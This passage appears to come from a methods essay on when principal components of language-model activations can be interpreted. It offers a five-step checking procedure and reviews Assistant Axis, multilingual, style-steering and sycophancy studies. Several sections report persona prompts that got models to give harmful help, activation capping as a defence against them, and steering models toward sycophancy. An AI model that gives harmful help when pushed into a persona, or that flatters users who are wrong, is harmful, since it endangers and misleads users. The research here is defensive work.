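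PCA ranks components by how much activations vary along them across the chosen prompts, not by how much they matter to the model. To claim that PC1 matters most for some behaviour, a researcher has to change the activations along PC1 and compare the effect with that of equal-sized changes along lower components and random directions. Repeating the comparison with changes proportional to each direction's standard deviation distinguishes a strong response to a direction from a wide spread of activations along it.

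## When is it justified to confine claims to the leading components?

Confining claims to the leading components is justified when they have more variance than noise would produce, a clear eigengap separates the last of them from the next component, and they recur in prompts not used to fit them. The remaining components may still be real, because a failed test shows only that there are too few prompts to determine them. Stopping after two components because most papers do so is not justified.

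### Five steps

The procedure starts with the cheapest checks, and a failure can end it early.

1. Count the independent items. Every later calculation depends on n, and counting repeats or near-duplicates as items makes chance patterns look reliable. What counts as an item depends on what the claim is about.
2. Compare the eigenvalues with a null, such as shuffled data. If noise alone could give a component its variance, there is no reason to interpret its direction. The usual nulls tend to let too many components through, so passing is only a minimum requirement.
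3. Check the eigengap below the last component that the claim covers. If the gap is small, the next set of prompts may mix that component with the one below it. A claim about a single axis needs a gap above it as well.
4. Test the direction on separate prompts. Steps 2 and 3 rely on assumptions about the noise, and a fresh sample or a split-half check relies on fewer of them. Cosines are the right measure for an axis and principal angles for a subspace.
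5. Test the meaning on held-out prompts, either with outside ratings or by changing the activations along the direction. A direction can recur in every sample because of prompt length or a template. An intervention also needs a comparison with equal-sized changes along random directions.

For step 3, the leakage formula gives a rough minimum for the ratio of a component's variance to its neighbour's. If at most a tenth of the component's squared length may come from the neighbour, the ratio must be at least the following.

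| Independent items | Minimum ratio of variances |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 1.5 |
| 171 | 1.3 |
| 275 | 1.2 |

In Hollowell's emotion data, PC1 has 2.0 times the variance of PC2 and passes easily, but PC2 has only 1.16 times the variance of PC3 and fails. Chance tends to make sample variances differ more than the true variances do, so it is safer to treat a narrow pass as a failure.

### Three permitted claims

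Depending on the outcome of these steps, one can make a claim about an axis, a claim about a subspace only, or no claim. The figures in the example sentences below are invented.

| Claim | Outcome of the steps | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| An axis | Above noise, gaps on both sides, direction recurs, meaning holds on new prompts | "In 64 independent prompts, PC1 had 22 percent of the variance (largest noise component: 2 percent) and three times the variance of PC2. Its cosine between random halves was 0.88, and its scores on 40 new prompts correlated with human formality ratings at 0.7." |
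| A subspace only | Above noise, gaps at the edges of the block, span recurs but the axes rotate | "In 200 independent prompts, PC2 and PC3 rotated between halves, but their plane recurred (largest principal angle: 25 degrees). Some direction in the plane tracks formality on new prompts. Neither axis has an interpretation of its own." |
| None | Not above noise, or the span does not recur | "PC4 and later components did not recur in new prompts. This sample supports no claim about them, including the claim that they are noise." |

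A direction that passes the first four steps but fails the fifth is still reproducible. The researcher can report it as an axis of unknown meaning.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues computed their role vectors for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They combined five instructions per role with 240 questions, and used another language model to rate how fully each response stayed in character. Characters such as a bard, a ghost and a leviathan were at one end of PC1, and an evaluator, a reviewer and a consultant were at the other.

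They suspected that PC1 measured distance from the Assistant, the helpful character that these models play by default. To check, they projected the average activation from the models' default behaviour onto the first ten components. On PC1, it lay only 3 percent of the way from one end of the range of roles. On the other nine, it lay 27 to 50 percent of the way from the nearer end.

PC1 does well on the first two steps. The matrix contains at most 275 independent roles. In Llama, 19 components cover 70 percent of the variance, so PC1, the largest, must cover at least 3.7 percent. In white noise with 275 rows and Llama's 8,192 coordinates, the first component would cover about 0.5 percent. By the approximate formula for n items, a share of 3.7 percent implies a squared cosine of about 0.9 between PC1 and the true direction. PC1's minimum share is higher in the other two models, at 8.8 percent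 in Qwen and 17.5 percent in Gemma.

PC1 is also similar across the three models. Lu and colleagues calculated each role's loading, the cosine between its role vector and PC1, and found that the loadings correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. An arbitrary mixture of PC1 and PC2 would probably differ between models, so these correlations are indirect evidence of a sufficient eigengap. They don't test PC1 on new roles or questions, because all three models were given the same ones.

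A second run of the pipeline comes closer to such a test. Lu and colleagues replaced the roles with 240 traits and again found a PC1 that separated traits typical of an assistant, such as "methodical" and "calm", from traits such as "flippant" and "bitter". But they compared the two components by meaning, and a cosine would be stronger evidence. Fitting PC1 separately on two halves of the role list would provide one without new model runs.

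The higher components agree less well.

| Component | Loadings, Qwen with Llama | Loadings, Gemma with the other two | Cosine, base with instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | above 0.92 | above 0.92 | 0.93 |
| PC2 | 0.89 | below 0.61 | 0.87 |
| PC3 | 0.56 | near zero | 0.83 |

The figures in the last column are high partly because both versions of Gemma processed the same responses and so share sampling error, as neighbouring layers do.

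Lu and colleagues also interpreted PC2 and PC3. In Qwen and Llama, PC2 ran from collective characters, such as a swarm or a hive, to individuals, such as a teenager. In Gemma it ran from informal to systematic roles. They put question marks after their labels for PC3 and acknowledge that these readings are mainly qualitative and need steering experiments. That caution seems right, since PC2 might qualify as an axis in Qwen and Llama, but PC3 supports at most a claim about a subspace. Checking whether PC2 and PC3 in one model jointly predict PC2 loadings in another would show whether the models share a plane.

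Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis instead of PC1 for most of their experiments on behaviour. They defined this axis as the average default activation minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. They recommend this difference of means to others because PC1 may not be the Assistant direction in another model. In all three models, the axis's cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer.

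The interventions give good evidence about what the axis does. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that tell a model to adopt a character willing to help with something harmful. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, and steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful responses. They also tried activation capping, which raises an activation's position on the axis when it falls below a set floor. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama without lowering performance on four capability tests. They chose the layers and the floor using results from these same tests, so the effect on new prompts may be smaller.

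These results support the difference of means directly, but PC1 less directly, because the support for PC1 depends on a comparison in which Lu and colleagues found the two directions about equally effective.

### The same axis in 31 languages

A later study shows how much the population of prompts matters. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the difference of means for Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages, using a random sample of 30 roles and 50 questions. They did not interpret any principal components.

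Two independent English runs gave axes with a cosine of 0.969. The English axis also had a cosine of 0.964 with the axis Lu and colleagues published from the full set of roles and questions. A difference of means can therefore be very stable with only 30 roles. The comparison with the full set is more useful, because repeat runs with the same roles and questions would show only the variation between generated responses.

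Cosines between the English axis and those of the other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Two independent Swahili runs agreed at 0.886, so the Swahili axis is somewhat noisier. The correction for unreliability from the previous sections gives

0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41.

Noise therefore explains very little of the difference. Translation may explain more of it, since GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and no person checked the translations. The model also played roles less fully in languages with little text on the web, where 38 percent of responses counted as full role-play, compared with 82 percent in the languages with the most text. But Yoo and colleagues found the same trend across languages when they used all the responses, so filtering the responses can't be the whole cause.

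The differences affect the interventions. In all 30 other languages, the model's default state lay below the floor calibrated in English, so activation capping would alter its ordinary behaviour. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant in nine languages, steering along a language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis. The original result therefore supports a claim about an axis for English prompts, and even a perfect split-half check on English data could not have shown that the claim holds in Swahili.

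### Style axes from 30 completions

In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu used 20 writing prompts and sampled 30 completions of each. They decided in advance to keep the first two components. They steered the model in both directions along each component and had a second model, Llama 3 8B, name the difference between the resulting texts.

They also asked eight people which stylistic controls they would want for each prompt. A component's label counted as a match if its text-embedding similarity to a requested control was at least 0.65. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8 percent of the labels matched (the precision), and the labels covered an average of 43.6 percent of a person's requests (the recall). People asked for 3.9 controls on average, so two components could have covered at most 51.7 percent.

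A broad label such as "formality" will often match something that one of eight people requested, so the 72.8 percent needs a baseline. Mallavarapu and Gu ran PCA on embeddings of the completed texts instead of the model's activations and got 38.4 percent precision and 21.2 percent recall. This suggests the activations contain stylistic information that is harder to find in the text embeddings. People compared the steered texts with their labels, and 75.6 percent of their ratings were "mostly accurate" or "highly accurate".

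The evidence for stable directions is weaker. Mallavarapu and Gu repeated the sampling with nine random seeds and found that 82.5 percent of the labels reappeared among the first two components. But two quite different directions can receive the same label. If a component had a true share of 3.2 percent, the directions from two draws of 30 completions would have a cosine of only about 0.5. The nine seeds provide 36 pairs of draws per prompt, so comparing the directions themselves would need no new data.

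These results support the claim that, for a given prompt, the first two components in Qwen3.5-4B often correspond to styles people want to control. They don't show that the vectors are accurate or that the same axes apply to other prompts. The result also depends on the model. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the precision was 35.3 percent, slightly below the text-only baseline, because the leading components mostly reflected the structure of the text.

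Mallavarapu and Gu make suitably modest claims for their writing tool *DimSteer*, whose sliders they call "interface hypotheses". Writers can preview each end of a slider, reset it or ignore it. The tool shows how much variation each component accounts for, and Mallavarapu and Gu warn that this figure is not a confidence score.

In a study with 16 writers, the sliders reduced mental demand, effort and frustration compared with prompting alone. Fifteen of them did not think they would have requested the same changes in a prompt. This is evidence that the sliders are useful, but they can be useful even if their directions are inaccurate. A vector that is half noise can still make a text more formal, because the other half points toward formality. Neither study interprets anything beyond the third component.

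### Objections to stopping early

Researchers often confine claims to the first two components out of habit, because a scatterplot has two axes. In the emotion data, this would put the cut between PC2 and PC3, the least stable place to stop. The eigengaps support a claim about PC1 alone, or about PC1 together with the plane of PC2 and PC3 if PC4's eigenvalue is far enough below theirs. A two-dimensional plot is still a good picture, but the number of components interpreted in the text should be based on the eigengaps.

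Choosing the cut after seeing the results also biases the choice. If a researcher correlates ten meaningless components with ratings of 45 items, the chance that at least one correlation is significant at the 5 percent level is about 40 percent, and the largest will typically be around 0.28. Selecting components because their extreme items seem to share a theme has the same problem and is harder to correct for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists cherry-picked examples and missing baselines among the field's general problems. The researcher can fix the rule before running PCA, as Mallavarapu and Gu did, or choose the cut on half of the items and test it on the other half. Fixing the number of components at two prevents selection but doesn't show that two is the right number.

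A more serious worry is that safety-relevant structure may have little variance. For example, Lu and colleagues had models play a role and then gave them a harmful request. The position on the Assistant Axis during the role-play correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it explained at most 27 percent of the variance in that rate. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers, so the leading direction misses most of what separates the two roles.

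This is a good reason not to treat the discarded components as noise, but it doesn't make them interpretable. If a dangerous behaviour occurs in 2 of 64 prompts, PCA may spread its direction over many poorly determined components. A better way to find that direction is to collect more examples of the behaviour and compare them with matched harmless prompts. An analysis limited to the leading components can't rule out such a direction.

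Many components can also work well together when no single one is stable. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to control sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They took the differences between the activations for 200 pairs of sycophantic and honest prompts and kept the first 100 or 150 components, depending on the model. During generation, they multiplied the part of each activation inside this subspace by β² and the rest by β. Values of β above 1 made the model more honest, and values below 1 made it more sycophantic.

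Across nine combinations of model and data set, the average rank correlation between β and honesty was 0.92. Adding the difference of means at various strengths gave a correlation of −0.12. But when Chen and colleagues looked at the first ten components separately, one end consistently favoured analytical words, while the other favoured a mix of words of agreement and code fragments.

There is no contradiction, because the method depends only on the subspace, and rotating the 100 axes inside it would change nothing. The success therefore supports using this subspace for steering, but it is not evidence that component 37 has a meaning of its own. The result also depends on how many components are kept. With other numbers, the average correlation fell to 0.09. Chen and colleagues chose the number by how well the subspace separated the two kinds of prompt, which is better than choosing it from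 the steering results. Repeating the experiment with a random subspace of the same size would show how much of the effect depends on PCA.

### Alternatives and their costs

When a component fails one of the five steps, the best alternative depends on which step it fails.

| Alternative | Cost | Assumption | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| More items | New prompts, roles or words, which may run out | New items come from the same population | Noise and mixing |
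| More repeats | More generated text | The existing items are the right ones | Noise within each item |
| Difference of means | A label for every item | The groups differ only in the concept | Weak directions and mixing |
| Claim about a subspace | No names for individual axes | Clear gaps at its edges | Mixing |
| Sparse PCA | A tuning choice | The direction uses few coordinates | Noise |

Adding items usually helps more than adding texts about the same items. Suppose unrelated differences between items contribute a noise variance of 1 per coordinate, and differences between texts about one item contribute 4. With 640 items and one text each, the noise variance is 5 per item. With 64 items and ten texts each, averaging reduces it to 1.4, but there are only a tenth as many items. Well above the detection threshold, the ratio of noise to signal in the component is then 2.8 times as high as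 with 640 items. Near the threshold, some averaging can be worthwhile because it helps to detect the direction.

Labels don't remove the need for many prompts either. If half of n prompts have a property that shifts the activations by a distance Δ, then θ = Δ²/4 when the noise variance is 1. The difference of means has a squared cosine with the true direction of

cos² = 1 / (1 + γ/θ).

This is the formula for PC1 without its numerator, so a difference of means still needs nθ ≈ 9d to reach a squared cosine of 0.9. Labels remove the detection threshold, however. With 64 prompts and θ = 4, PC1 would be unrelated to the true direction, while the difference of means would have a cosine of 0.24 with it. Labels also prevent most mixing. A neighbouring direction of equal variance would contribute only about 1/n of the squared length, or 0.016 with 64 prompts, whereas PCA could not separate the two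 directions at all.

Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than most other methods on recent benchmarks of steering and concept detection, and that it generally trails simple supervised methods. They attribute this to its reliance on variance and its requirement that directions be at right angles. But supervised methods can find only concepts that someone has already labelled, so PCA remains useful for exploration. Supervised methods also don't always do better. Chen and colleagues got much more predictable control from PCA than from a difference of means, although they also changed the form of the intervention. In the comparison by He and colleagues, neither method was consistently better.

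Whether sparse PCA works depends on how many non-zero coordinates the true direction has. Shen and colleagues analyse a direction with variance d^α and d^β non-zero coordinates, with n fixed and d growing. Sparse PCA can succeed whenever α is greater than β, but if α is less than β, even an estimator given the positions of the non-zero coordinates fails.

Knowing which coordinates a direction uses can make PC1 more accurate if there are few of them. In a calculation with 64 prompts, PC1 computed from all 4,096 coordinates has a squared cosine of 0.49 with the medium direction (θ = 64). If the direction used only 64 coordinates and an oracle identified them, the squared cosine would be 0.98. With 1,000 coordinates it would be 0.80, and with all 4,096 there would be no improvement. A real method has to find the coordinates itself and will do worse. In a residual stream, it may also pick out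 the few coordinates with massive activations, so a sparse component needs the same tests of meaning as an ordinary one.
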